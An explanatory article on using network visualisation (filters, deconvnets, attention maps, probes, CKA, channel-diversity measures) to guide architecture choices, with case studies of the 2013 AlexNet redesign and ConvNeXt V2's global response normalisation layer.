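# Using visualisation to guide neural network design, and whether it changes architectures in practice

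## What can be seen inside a network, and which design decisions it can inform

Visualisation-guided design means looking at what a trained neural network has learned and using the findings to change the network's structure or training. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another using adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer, measures the error (the loss) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. People choose the architecture (the kinds of layers, their sizes and their order), how the loss is calculated and the training schedule.

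Most improvements to these design choices come from trial and error, by training many variants and keeping the one that scores best. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call that process inefficient and opaque. They argue that linking design choices to their effects inside a model would narrow the range of variants worth training. Making that link requires inspection, which here means looking at a network's internals, as pictures or plotted statistics, to find out what it has learned.

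### From pixels to channels

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values. A convolutional layer slides a filter, a small grid of learned weights, over the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the products to produce one number in the output.

A small example comes from Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook. The image is 6 pixels high and 8 wide, with white pixels (1) at both sides and black ones (0) in the four middle columns. The filter has just two weights, 1 and −1, side by side, so it takes each pixel and subtracts the one to its right. Every row of the image gives the same result:

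| | |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Output | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0 |

The output is 1 where white turns to black, −1 where black turns to white, and 0 elsewhere. If the image is turned on its side, every output is 0, because this filter responds only to vertical edges. Such a filter can also be learned instead of written by hand. The textbook trains one from random weights, using only the image and the desired output. After ten steps the weights were about 1.04 and −0.93.

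Each filter's grid of outputs is called a channel, or feature map, and a layer usually has many filters. Many networks then apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the example, ReLU would replace the −1 with zero, so the network would need a second filter, with weights −1 and 1, to mark the black-to-white edge in a separate channel. A filter whose sums are negative on almost every image produces a dead channel, a grid of zeros that adds no information.

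Colour images have three channels (red, green and blue), and each deeper layer receives one channel from every filter in the layer below. Each filter holds a separate small grid of weights for every incoming channel, and the layer adds up the results. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* cautions against reading each channel as the detector of one thing, because training makes channels useful jointly, and an edge may correspond to a combination of channels rather than a single one.

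Stride is the number of pixels a filter moves between applications. A larger stride saves computation because the filter is applied at fewer positions, but it can lose detail. At stride 2, the filter in the example compares pixel 1 with pixel 2, then 3 with 4, 5 with 6 and 7 with 8. The edges lie between pixels 2 and 3 and between pixels 6 and 7, so all four outputs are 0 and later layers cannot recover either edge from this channel.

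### From words and patches to tokens

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed the transformer for machine translation, and most language models now use some form of it. A transformer processes tokens, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that each stand for a piece of text or a patch of an image. Tokens exchange information through attention. From every token the layer computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer multiplies that token's query entry by entry with each token's key and adds up the products, which gives one score per key. It divides the scores by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax then turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The result is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values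 stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole step is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

An attention map is a picture of attention weights. As an example with invented numbers, in the text "the dog barked", the query of "barked" might give scores of 1 with "the", 4 with "dog" and 2 with itself. If each key has four entries, the scores are divided by √4, which gives 0.5, 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.14, 0.63 and 0.23, so "barked" attends mostly to "dog".

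Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned weights. It adds the result to the token's old vector, so the vector has the same number of entries in every layer. This makes a token's states easy to compare across layers.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the same design to images. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, flattens the pixel values of each patch into a list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to make a token. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels, cut into patches $P$ pixels wide, gives $N = HW/P^2$ tokens, so a 224 by 224 image with patches 16 pixels wide gives 196. The model adds a learned position vector to each token and puts an extra class token, which represents no patch, at the front of the sequence. The classifier takes the final state of the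 class token as its input. The smallest model in the paper has 12 layers of 12 heads, so an image of that size produces 144 attention maps, each a grid of 197 by 197 weights. Anyone inspecting the model has to choose which maps to look at, or average them.

### Ways of looking inside

The simplest pictures show the weights of the first layer. Each filter there covers a patch of the raw image, so its weights can be displayed as a small colour picture. The filter responds most when the patch resembles that picture, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto. Well-trained filters tend to look smooth, often like stripes or blobs of colour. Speckled filters can be a sign that training stopped too early or that regularisation (the penalties that discourage overfitting) was weak. Deeper filters operate on channels instead of colours, so their weights don't display well as pictures.

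Activation maps show each channel's output for a given image. They directly reveal dead channels, which stay blank across many images.

Feature visualisation synthesises an image that strongly excites a chosen unit. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, researchers started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the unit's response. Without constraints on the image, this produces high-frequency noise that excites the unit but resembles nothing in a photograph, so the researchers had to add them. A viewer may then no longer know which parts of the image come from the network and which come from the constraints.

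A designer who relies on a single clear image of a unit can be wrong about what the unit detects. The first image of one unit suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers made the method produce several different images and then checked real photographs, they found that fur texture mattered more, and that a spoon of similar colour and texture also excited the unit. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and car bodies.

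Transformers are usually visualised with attention maps. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) presents a tool that shows these maps for single heads or the whole model, and can also show the query and key entries behind one weight. Attention weights are easy to overinterpret because each is multiplied by a value vector, so a large weight on a token whose value is close to zero changes almost nothing. Histograms of token vector lengths or channel response strengths are a useful addition, since they reveal a few extreme tokens or many silent channels that would not be obvious in any single picture.

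Other tools, such as linear probes, give numbers. A linear probe is a linear model trained on a network's internal vectors to test what information they hold. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points, because probes take readings without affecting the network's training. They trained a probe on the output of each block of layers in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, to predict the image's class. The probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last.

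Their most informative experiment for a designer used a deliberately bad network of 128 layers that could not learn to classify handwritten digits. Adding a connection that bypassed the first 64 layers made the network trainable. The probes, unlike the falling loss, showed that the bypassed layers were wasted because no useful signal passed through them.

Researchers also place probes after each layer of a language model, and *LPASS (2025)* lists work that used them to find the components relevant to a task. However, teaching material from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, points out that someone must choose the labels in advance, and that a probe's success may not reflect how the model performs its own task. A layer can contain information that the rest of the network ignores.

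Similarity scores compare whole layers. The common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. Run the same $n$ examples through the network, and record one layer's activations in a matrix $X$ and another's in $Y$, with one row per example and each column shifted to average zero. Then

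$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 when both layers place the examples in the same pattern of similarity to one another, up to rotation and overall scale, and near 0 when the patterns have nothing in common. Two neighbouring layers with a score near 1 may be doing redundant work, though a small difference between them could still matter to the output.

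The final step of a language model multiplies a token's vector by a matrix to score every possible next token. The logit lens applies that same matrix to the vectors from intermediate layers, showing what the model would predict if it stopped there. In the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, the middle layers often already give a reasonable guess, which later layers refine. The earliest layers sometimes give nonsense, possibly because they hold no prediction yet, or because they encode one in a form that the final matrix cannot decode.

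### The decisions at stake

The table below lists design decisions in roughly the order a practitioner faces them. The signs in the last column are reasons to try a change, but they don't prove it will help.

| Decision | What to inspect | A sign that might prompt a change |
|---|---|---|
| Filter size and stride | First-layer weights, activation maps | Speckled filters, dead channels, lost detail |
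| A new or altered layer | Activation maps, histograms | The same blemish in many images, or many near-identical channels |
| Extra tokens | Attention maps, vector lengths | Heavy attention to tokens that carry little meaning |
| What to prune (remove from a trained network) | Similarity scores, probes, the logit lens | Layers, heads or channels that add almost nothing |
| Training loss or schedule | Feature visualisation, probes | Reliance on backgrounds, or layers that stay unused |

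### When inspection counts as guidance

A paper can contain both a visualisation and a better network without showing that one led to the other. Orgad and colleagues set a stricter standard. They define an action as a decision that people make in response to an interpretability finding, that they would not have made otherwise, and that serves a goal outside interpretability, such as accuracy or safety. By this standard, inspection guided a design only if it led to a decision that the designers would not otherwise have made. Alain and Bengio's experiment with the bypassed layers does not qualify, because they diagnosed the fault but did not redesign the network. Automatic pruning is a borderline case, because a program may rank thousands of channels by a statistic and delete the lowest without anyone looking at them. Inspection guided that design if looking at the network's internals led someone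 to the ranking rule.

The order of events is the best available clue to whether a case passes.

Sometimes researchers inspect a network, notice a fault that the score had not singled out, and then change the design. In the 2013 ImageNet case, researchers changed filter size and stride after viewing a network's early layers. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks with Identity Layers* (2023) followed the same order. Earlier measurements had shown that neighbouring layers of oversized image classifiers hold extremely similar features, and the researchers cite this as their reason for trying to reduce the similarity and so obtain networks with fewer active weights.

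Suppose a classifier scores poorly because it misses small objects. Its designers plot the activation maps, find that fine detail disappears at the second layer, and reduce the stride there. The poor score would have prompted some change anyway, so inspection deserves credit only for the choice of this change over the alternatives. It deserves less if stride was among the first things the designers would have varied.

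Sometimes a design change comes first and inspection is used afterwards to explain it, as with the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues justified attention by its computing cost per layer, how much of the work can run in parallel, and the short path it creates between distant words. They then examined attention maps of the trained models, found heads that appeared to perform different tasks, and said that attention might make models more interpretable as a "side benefit". Their argument for the design did not rely on inspection, although what people see in a finished network may well guide the next one.

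Applying the test takes judgement, because nobody observes what the designers would have done without the visualisation, and a paper may not present the work in the order it was done. The claim that visualisation guided a design is more believable the more specific the fault it revealed and the more directly the remedy follows from that fault. An ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps one component, can show that the change produced the gain, but not that inspection led to the change or that the designers would have missed it by simply training a few more variants.

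## Choosing filter size and stride from pictures of the early layers

The best-known case of inspection changing a design began with the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won with a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. Its top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class was not among the program's five best guesses, was 16.4%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Top-1 error, a stricter measure, counts only the best guess.

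Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, complained that nobody understood why such networks performed so well, which left researchers to improve them by trial and error. They trained their own copy of AlexNet, visualised its layers, and changed the first two because of what they saw.

### How the deconvnet traces an activation back to pixels

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The first layer applies 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels, at stride 4. Max pooling then shrinks the resulting channels by keeping only the largest value in each 3 by 3 window and moving the window two positions at a time.

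Deeper filters can't be displayed directly as first-layer ones can, so Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the trained network's own layers in reverse. It works as follows:

1. Pass an image through the network. At every max-pooling window, record where the largest value was. These records are called switches.
2. Pick one activation in the layer of interest and set all the others in that layer to zero.
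3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
4. Rectify: apply ReLU, because the activations of the original network are never negative.
5. Filter: apply the layer's filters in transposed form, which means flipping each one vertically and horizontally. The result approximates the activity in the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the result is an image.

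Suppose a window holds the values 2, 7, 1 and 3. Pooling passes on the 7, and the switch records that it was in the second position. If a 5 later comes back down through that window, unpooling puts it in the second position and outputs 0, 5, 0, 0.

The final picture looks like a fragment of the original photograph in which the parts that contributed most to the chosen activation stand out. For each channel, the researchers reconstructed the nine strongest activations from the 50,000 validation images, which the network had not seen in training, and displayed them next to the matching patches of the photographs. The patches for one channel in the fifth layer seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that the channel was responding to the grass behind the objects.

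Zeiler and Fergus checked that the pictures were accurate by sliding a grey square over test photographs. A channel's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure the deconvnet had highlighted. They acknowledge that the method shows only one activation at a time, so it misses anything a layer encodes jointly across many activations.

The deconvnet procedure is close to backpropagation, which training uses to calculate how each input affects an output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) showed that visualisation by backpropagation generalises the deconvnet. The main difference is at the ReLU step. Backpropagation blocks the returning signal wherever the original activation was zero, while the deconvnet blocks it wherever the returning signal itself is negative. In a footnote to the version of their paper published in 2014, Zeiler and Fergus say that they also tried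 backpropagation's rule and got much less clear pictures, though a clearer picture isn't necessarily more faithful.

### Faults in the first two layers

Zeiler and Fergus report several faults, and they didn't need the deconvnet for all of them.

| What they saw | Where they saw it | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| A few filters dominated the rest | First-layer filters, during their own training run | Rescaled any filter whose weights grew too large |
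| Very high and very low frequencies with little in between, and some dead features | AlexNet's first-layer filters | Cut filter size from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7, and stride from 4 to 2 |
| Aliasing | Deconvnet pictures of AlexNet's second layer | Cut first-layer stride from 4 to 2 |

Frequency here means how often brightness alternates across an image. Stripes that repeat every 8 pixels have a frequency of 1/8 cycle per pixel. A first layer with few filters for the middle frequencies responds to fine texture and broad patches of colour, but poorly to the detail in between.

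Aliasing occurs when samples are too far apart to capture a fine pattern, which then appears as a false coarse one. Recording a pattern correctly takes at least two samples per cycle. A filter at stride 4 takes one sample every 4 pixels, so its channel can represent at most 1/8 cycle per pixel. At stride 2 the limit is 1/4.

At stride 4, a filter that responds to stripes repeating every 5 pixels samples the image at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. Those positions fall 0, 4/5, 3/5, 2/5, 1/5 and again 0 of the way through a stripe cycle. The channel's output therefore completes one cycle every 20 pixels, and later layers receive stripes four times as wide as the real ones. At stride 2, the filter takes two and a half samples per cycle, which is enough to keep the true spacing. Stripes that repeat every 3 pixels would still have the wrong spacing, so the smaller stride reduces aliasing without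 removing it.

The smaller stride is the change that follows most directly from the fault, but the deconvnet may have produced some of the artefacts itself. When it projects back through a stride-4 layer, it places copies of an 11-pixel-wide filter every 4 pixels. Since 11 is not a multiple of 4, some pixels lie under three copies and others under two, which could leave a faint regular grid in the picture. Zeiler and Fergus don't separate this effect from aliasing in the network.

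The case for smaller filters is weaker, because an 11 by 11 filter can represent a middle frequency at least as well as a 7 by 7 one. Another reason for shrinking the filters may have been to limit computation. Halving the stride quadruples the number of positions at which each filter applies, so with the old filter size it would have raised the first layer's multiplications per image from 105 million to about 422 million.

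The researchers fixed the dominating filters differently, by limiting each filter's root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average of its squared weights. Whenever a filter's RMS exceeded 0.1, they scaled all its weights down to bring the RMS back to 0.1, so a filter with an RMS of 0.4 would have every weight divided by 4. They call this step crucial in the first layer, where the inputs are pixel values from about −128 to 128. Large inputs produce large weight updates, which lets a few filters outgrow the others early in training. They saw this fault in their own training run and don't report finding it in Krizhevsky's filters.

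Pictures taken during training also helped Zeiler and Fergus decide how long to train their network. The lower layers settled within a few epochs (passes through the training images), but features in the upper layers emerged only after 40 to 50. They concluded that such networks need to train until they fully converge, and trained theirs for 70 epochs, which took about 12 days on one graphics card.

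### How much of the gain came from the pictures

The redesigned network made fewer errors than AlexNet on the validation images:

| Single network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as its designers reported it | 40.7% | 18.2% |
| The copy that Zeiler and Fergus trained | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Redesigned network with wider layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

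The copy matched the original closely, so the gain of 2.1 points in top-1 error is unlikely to come from a poorly trained baseline. But the redesigned network differed from the copy in more than its first layer. Its second layer used stride 2 instead of 1, and every filter in its third, fourth and fifth layers received every incoming channel. In AlexNet, some filters received only half the channels because its designers had split the network across two graphics cards. Zeiler and Fergus ran no ablation to separate the effects of these changes, and don't say whether they also applied the rescaling to their copy of AlexNet.

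AlexNet's first layer has 11 × 11 × 3 × 96 = 34,848 weights, and the new one has 7 × 7 × 3 × 96 = 14,112. But each filter now applies at 110 × 110 positions instead of 55 × 55, so the number of multiplications rises from about 105 million to 171 million. In the fourth layer, connecting each of the 384 filters to all 384 incoming channels instead of 192 doubles the weights from about 0.66 million to 1.33 million. This adds more than thirty times as many weights as were removed from the first layer.

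More weights don't always lower the error. In the redesigned network, doubling the size of the fully connected layers raised top-1 error slightly, to 38.8%. *Deep Roots* (2016) provides indirect evidence that dense connections weren't the main cause of the gain. It restricted which channels the filters received in several later networks, and accuracy stayed about the same with fewer weights and much less computation. However, those networks had different structures from AlexNet, and their restrictions were chosen for efficiency, whereas AlexNet's came from splitting the network across two graphics cards.

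The last row of the table shows a change that came from experimentation rather than from any picture. Zeiler and Fergus increased the number of filters in layers 3, 4 and 5 from 384, 384 and 256 to 512, 1,024 and 512, and top-1 error fell by a further 0.9 points, almost half the reduction from the redesign.

Later experiments tested some of the same choices with better controls. In *Return of the Devil in the Details*, Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) trained both kinds of network with the same procedure and dense connections throughout. The network with 11 by 11 filters at stride 4 had a top-5 error of 16.7%, and the one with 7 by 7 filters at stride 2 had 13.7%. Dense connections can't explain that gap because both networks had them, but width might. The better network also had 96 first-layer filters instead of 64 and twice as many filters in layers 3 to 5.

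Their results also show how much an ordinary training detail can matter. The widened network of 2013 had a top-5 error of 16.1% on the test images, and Chatfield and colleagues reached 13.7% with a similar but slightly narrower one. They think this is probably because they cut their training crops from the whole photograph, while earlier researchers used only its central square. The 2.4-point difference is larger than the 1.6-point difference in top-5 error between the 2013 redesign and the copy of AlexNet.

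Any benefit from the smaller stride in the 2013 redesign must have come from better information in the first two layers. The channels in layers 3 to 5 measured 13 by 13 in both networks, because the redesign moved some of the downsampling from the first layer to the second. In other networks, a smaller stride could also help by giving the deeper layers larger channels. Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, found that this accounts for most of the benefit of feeding a network larger images. When they varied the image size but adjusted the first layer's filters and stride to keep its pooled output the same size, most of the benefit disappeared.

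Some evidence suggests that coarse sampling discards useful information. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed max pooling from three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and raised the stride of the preceding convolutional layers to compensate. This left the number of weights unchanged, but error rose in all three networks, from 12.47% to 13.46% in the simplest and from 9.74% to 10.19% in the deepest. When they instead replaced each pooling layer with a convolutional layer at stride 2, the deepest network's error fell to 9.08%. The effect of a stride therefore depends on the layers around it, and neither test isolates aliasing, since both also removed the pooling.

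The 2013 case still meets the standard that Orgad and colleagues set for actionable findings. The researchers saw specific faults and cite them as their reason for changing the first layer, and the smaller stride is a direct response to aliasing. It is unknown how much of the 2.1 points came from the change. Filter size and stride are also obvious things to vary, so a team without pictures could have tried 7 by 7 filters at stride 2 fairly soon.

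### The 2013 contest and the story that followed

Zeiler and Fergus entered the 2013 ImageNet contest together, and Zeiler also entered as the company Clarifai. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists a top-5 error of 13.5% for the joint team and 11.7% for Clarifai using only the contest's training images. Adding a model trained on other images lowered Clarifai's error to 11.2%, the best result in the contest. Both teams said deconvnet visualisation had helped them choose their architectures.

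These contest results are weaker evidence than the comparison with AlexNet. All those scores came from averaging several networks, and the joint team described using "a range of different architectures", so some of its advantage could be due to chance, from trying many variants. Another entrant, Andrew Howard, reached 13.6%, almost exactly the joint team's score, mainly by transforming the training and test images in more ways and combining networks that worked at different resolutions. He does not mention visualisation in his description of the method.

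The case nevertheless became a standard argument for looking inside networks. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues wrote in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) that the deconvnet had suggested smaller filters, which led to the best ImageNet performance of 2013. Their summary omits the stride, the dense connections and the wider layers. It also credits the deconvnet for a change based largely on first-layer filters, which can be displayed without it.

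### First layers since 2013

The smaller first layer influenced the next generation of networks, but later designers justified their choices differently. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), which introduced the VGG networks, notes that the best entries of 2013 "utilised smaller receptive window size and smaller stride" in the first layer. One of the two entries it cites came from a New York University team that included Fergus, so that entry's smaller first layer wasn't an independent discovery.

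VGG took the trend to its limit, with 3 by 3 filters at stride 1 in every layer. Simonyan and Zisserman argued for this by counting weights. Three 3 by 3 layers in a row cover the same 7 by 7 area as one larger layer. If every layer has $C$ channels going in and $C$ coming out, the two options need

$$3\,(3^2C^2)=27C^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 7^2C^2=49C^2$$

weights. The stack is therefore cheaper, and it applies ReLU three times instead of once, which lets it compute more complicated functions. They tested a similar trade by replacing each pair of 3 by 3 layers in one network with a single 5 by 5 layer, and top-1 error rose by 7 points. *On filter design in deep convolutional neural network* (2024), a review, likewise explains VGG's small filters by the computing cost of larger ones.

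The VGG experiments were about depth, and used small filters mainly as a way to add it. Zeiler and Fergus had already found signs that depth mattered, though they did so by deleting layers rather than by looking at pictures. Removing two middle convolutional layers from their copy of AlexNet raised top-1 error from 40.5% to 45.4%, and also removing two fully connected layers raised it to 71.3%.

Applying filters at every pixel takes a lot of computation. In the deeper VGG networks, the second layer alone needs about 1.85 billion multiplications per image, and training one network took two to three weeks on four graphics cards. Many later designers went back to larger strides, as the table shows. Its last column gives the highest frequency, in cycles per pixel, a single first-layer channel can represent.

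| Network | Year | First-layer filter | Stride | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 11 by 11 | 4 | 1/8 |
| Redesigned AlexNet | 2013 | 7 by 7 | 2 | 1/4 |
| VGG | 2014 | 3 by 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 7 by 7 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Vision transformer | 2020 | 16 by 16 | 16 | 1/32 |
| ConvNeXt | 2022 | 4 by 4 | 4 | 1/8 |

ResNet-50, a standard image classifier for years, has the same first-layer filter size and stride as the 2013 redesign. But ConvNeXt, a later convolutional network with several features taken from transformers, uses a stride of 4, as AlexNet did, and its first-layer filters don't overlap.

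The vision transformer seems to depart furthest from the lesson of 2013. It turns patches into tokens with an operation equivalent to a convolution whose stride equals its filter size. With patches 16 pixels wide, a single channel can represent only stripes that repeat every 32 pixels or more.

This limit applies to each channel separately, so it is less harmful than it sounds. Several filters can respond to the same pattern at different positions within a patch, and together record detail that any one of them would miss. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours contains 768 numbers, and each token in the smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested also has 768 entries, so the first layer need not discard any information.

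AlexNet's first layer also produced more numbers than it received, but after ReLU and max pooling there were 27 × 27 × 96 = 69,984, fewer than half the number in the image. In the 2013 redesign, the second layer received 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400. The smaller stride may therefore have helped partly by passing about four times as many numbers to the second layer, whether or not aliasing was the main problem.

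Computation is a major constraint on patch size in vision transformers. Halving the patch width captures finer detail in each token but produces four times as many tokens and about sixteen times as many attention weights in every head.

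## Repairing faulty feature maps with a new or altered layer

Some faults come from a missing or unsuitable operation rather than from the settings of an existing layer, such as filter size or stride. Repairing them means adding or replacing a layer. ConvNeXt V2 is an image classifier whose designers added a layer after visualising its channels, and they also tested several alternatives to that layer.

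### Collapsed channels in ConvNeXt

The original ConvNeXt learned from labelled photographs. In *ConvNeXt V2*, Woo, Debnath and colleagues (2023) wanted to train it first on unlabelled ones as a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. They would then fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled images. Vision transformers trained this way had clearly outperformed the same transformers trained on labels alone.

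For pre-training, Woo and colleagues hid 60% of each image in squares of 32 by 32 pixels. Ordinary convolution let information leak from the hidden squares, so they switched to sparse convolution, which computes outputs only at visible positions. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning rose from 79.3% to 83.7%. But the same model, which has 89 million weights, had already reached 83.8% after long training on labels alone, so masked pre-training had not improved accuracy.

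That disappointing score prompted the researchers to display the activation maps of 64 channels as small squares. Many channels were dead, others were saturated (strongly active almost everywhere), and many of the rest looked like copies of one another. Each ConvNeXt block contains a layer that multiplies the number of channels by four, followed by GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and a second layer that reduces the number again. This collapse appeared mainly in the expanded channels.

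A picture of 64 channels might be unrepresentative, so Woo and colleagues also measured how much the channels differed. They flattened each channel's map into a list of numbers $X_i$ and averaged the cosine distance over all pairs of the $C$ channels in a layer:

$$D=\frac{1}{C^2}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\frac{1-\cos(X_i,X_j)}{2}$$

The cosine is 1 when two maps have the same pattern, whatever their strength, and 0 when they are active in separate places. Suppose a layer has three channels that never overlap. Each of the six ordered pairs of different channels adds 1/2, and each channel paired with itself adds nothing, so $D = 3/9$, or about 0.33. If two of the channels are copies, only four pairs contribute and $D$ falls to 0.22. If all three are copies, it is 0. Saturated channels also lower $D$, because nearly constant maps resemble each other. The measure is less suited to dead channels,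 since the cosine with a map of zeros is undefined.

The researchers calculated $D$ for every layer of three models, using 1,000 validation images. The ConvNeXt with masked pre-training showed severe collapse. The ConvNeXt trained on labels lost diversity only in its last layers, and a vision transformer with masked pre-training kept its channels diverse throughout. This comparison is more informative than the picture alone because it links the fault to the combination of ConvNeXt and masked pre-training.

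### Global response normalisation, step by step

The layer that Woo and colleagues added, global response normalisation (GRN), rescales each channel according to its strength relative to the others. It goes directly after the expansion, where they had seen the collapse, and works as follows:

1. Measure each channel's strength by its norm $\lVert X_i\rVert$, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all positions.
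2. Divide each norm by the average norm of all $C$ channels, which gives a factor $N_i$.
3. Multiply every value in the channel by its factor.
4. Multiply the result by a learned number $\gamma$, add a learned number $\beta$, and add back the original channel.

In symbols,

$$N_i=\frac{\lVert X_i\rVert}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j}\lVert X_j\rVert},\qquad Y_i=\gamma\,X_iN_i+\beta+X_i$$

Both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ start at zero, so at first the layer passes its input on unchanged, and training determines how strongly it acts.

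Take three channels with norms of 4, 1 and 1. Their average is 2, so the factors are 2, 0.5 and 0.5. If training has brought $\gamma$ to 1 and left $\beta$ at 0, the outputs are:

| Channel | Norm before | Factor | Total multiplier | Norm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Channel A was four times as strong as the others and is now eight times as strong. Widening the gap doesn't fix dead or duplicated channels in a single pass, because multiplying a map of zeros leaves it at zero and two identical channels receive identical factors. Any benefit has to build up during training, as the layer changes how each channel's growth affects the rest. Woo and colleagues took the idea from lateral inhibition in the brain, where an active neuron suppresses its neighbours. They don't derive why such competition should make channels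 more varied, so the evidence for the layer is experimental.

After retraining with GRN, they measured $D$ again. It stayed high in all layers, much as in the vision transformer. Accuracy rose too:

| Model | Training | Without GRN | With GRN | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 89 million weights | Labels only | 83.8% | 84.3% | 0.5 |
| Base | Masked, then fine-tuned | 83.7% | 84.6% | 0.9 |
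| Large, 198 million weights | Labels only | 84.3% | 84.5% | 0.2 |
| Large | Masked, then fine-tuned | 84.4% | 85.6% | 1.2 |

The gain was larger under masked pre-training, where the collapse had been worst, which is consistent with GRN helping by preventing collapse. The smaller gain under supervised training shows that GRN also helps somewhat when collapse is not severe.

GRN can't repair a network that has already finished pre-training. Accuracy was 80.6% when the researchers added the layer only for fine-tuning and 78.8% when they removed it before fine-tuning, compared with 83.7% for a model that never had it. Both changes presumably reduced accuracy because the other weights had adapted to the layer's presence or absence.

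### What the picture added to trying known layers

Woo and colleagues also put existing layers in the place of GRN:

| Layer added to the base model | Accuracy after masked pre-training and fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 83.7% |
| Batch normalisation | 80.5% |
| Local response normalisation | 83.2% |
| Layer normalisation | 83.8% |
| Squeeze-and-excite | 84.4% |
| CBAM | 84.5% |
| GRN | 84.6% |

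Squeeze-and-excite averages each channel to a single number, feeds those numbers through a small network and uses the outputs to strengthen or weaken each channel. CBAM, the convolutional block attention module, does something similar but also weights positions in the image. With either module, the model had 109 million parameters instead of 89 million.

A team that had never looked at an activation map could therefore have obtained 0.7 or 0.8 of the 0.9 points by trying a layer already in the literature. Such a layer would probably have been easy to think of, since Sanghyun Woo and In So Kweon, who both worked on ConvNeXt V2, had helped to design CBAM in 2018. GRN's remaining accuracy advantage is 0.1 or 0.2 points, which could be noise because Woo and colleagues give one figure per setting without a spread over repeated runs. GRN also uses 20 million fewer weights, which is a firmer advantage.

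The visualisation narrowed the search, since redundant channels are a reason to try layers that reweight channels, and the location of the collapse suggests where to put them. This was useful because each test required 800 epochs of pre-training before fine-tuning, and three of the five known layers didn't noticeably help. But the diagnosis wasn't specific enough to identify the right layer. Local response normalisation also makes channels compete, though only with their near neighbours in the list of channels, and it lowered accuracy.

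The researchers also settled the form of GRN by trial and error, after inspection had led them to this kind of layer. When they measured a channel's strength by its average instead of its norm, the gain disappeared (83.7%). Using the sum of absolute values gave 84.3%, and leaving out the step that adds back the original channel gave 84.0%. Training became unstable when they applied the division without first reducing each channel to one number.

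In *DiCo*, Ai, Fan and colleagues (2025) found a similar fault in a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. Attention maps of existing diffusion transformers showed that each token attended mostly to its near neighbours, so the researchers replaced attention with 3 by 3 convolutions, which need less computation, but the images got slightly worse. A plot of each channel's average activation in the last layer showed that many channels were close to zero. They then added compact channel attention, which is similar to squeeze-and-excite but simpler, with a single learned layer.

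They scored the images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard classifier extracts from generated and real images. Lower is better. For their small model the results were:

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| Self-attention | 54.00 |
| Convolution without channel attention | 54.78 |
| Convolution with squeeze-and-excite | 50.89 |
| Convolution with compact channel attention | 49.97 |
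| The same, with 7 by 7 filters | 47.49 |

Squeeze-and-excite alone gave about four fifths of the improvement, almost the same share as in ConvNeXt V2. Enlarging the filters, which requires no diagnosis, improved FID by another 2.5 points but slowed image generation by about 13%. Both cases suggest that looking at channels can help identify a useful fix, but an existing layer may provide most of the benefit.

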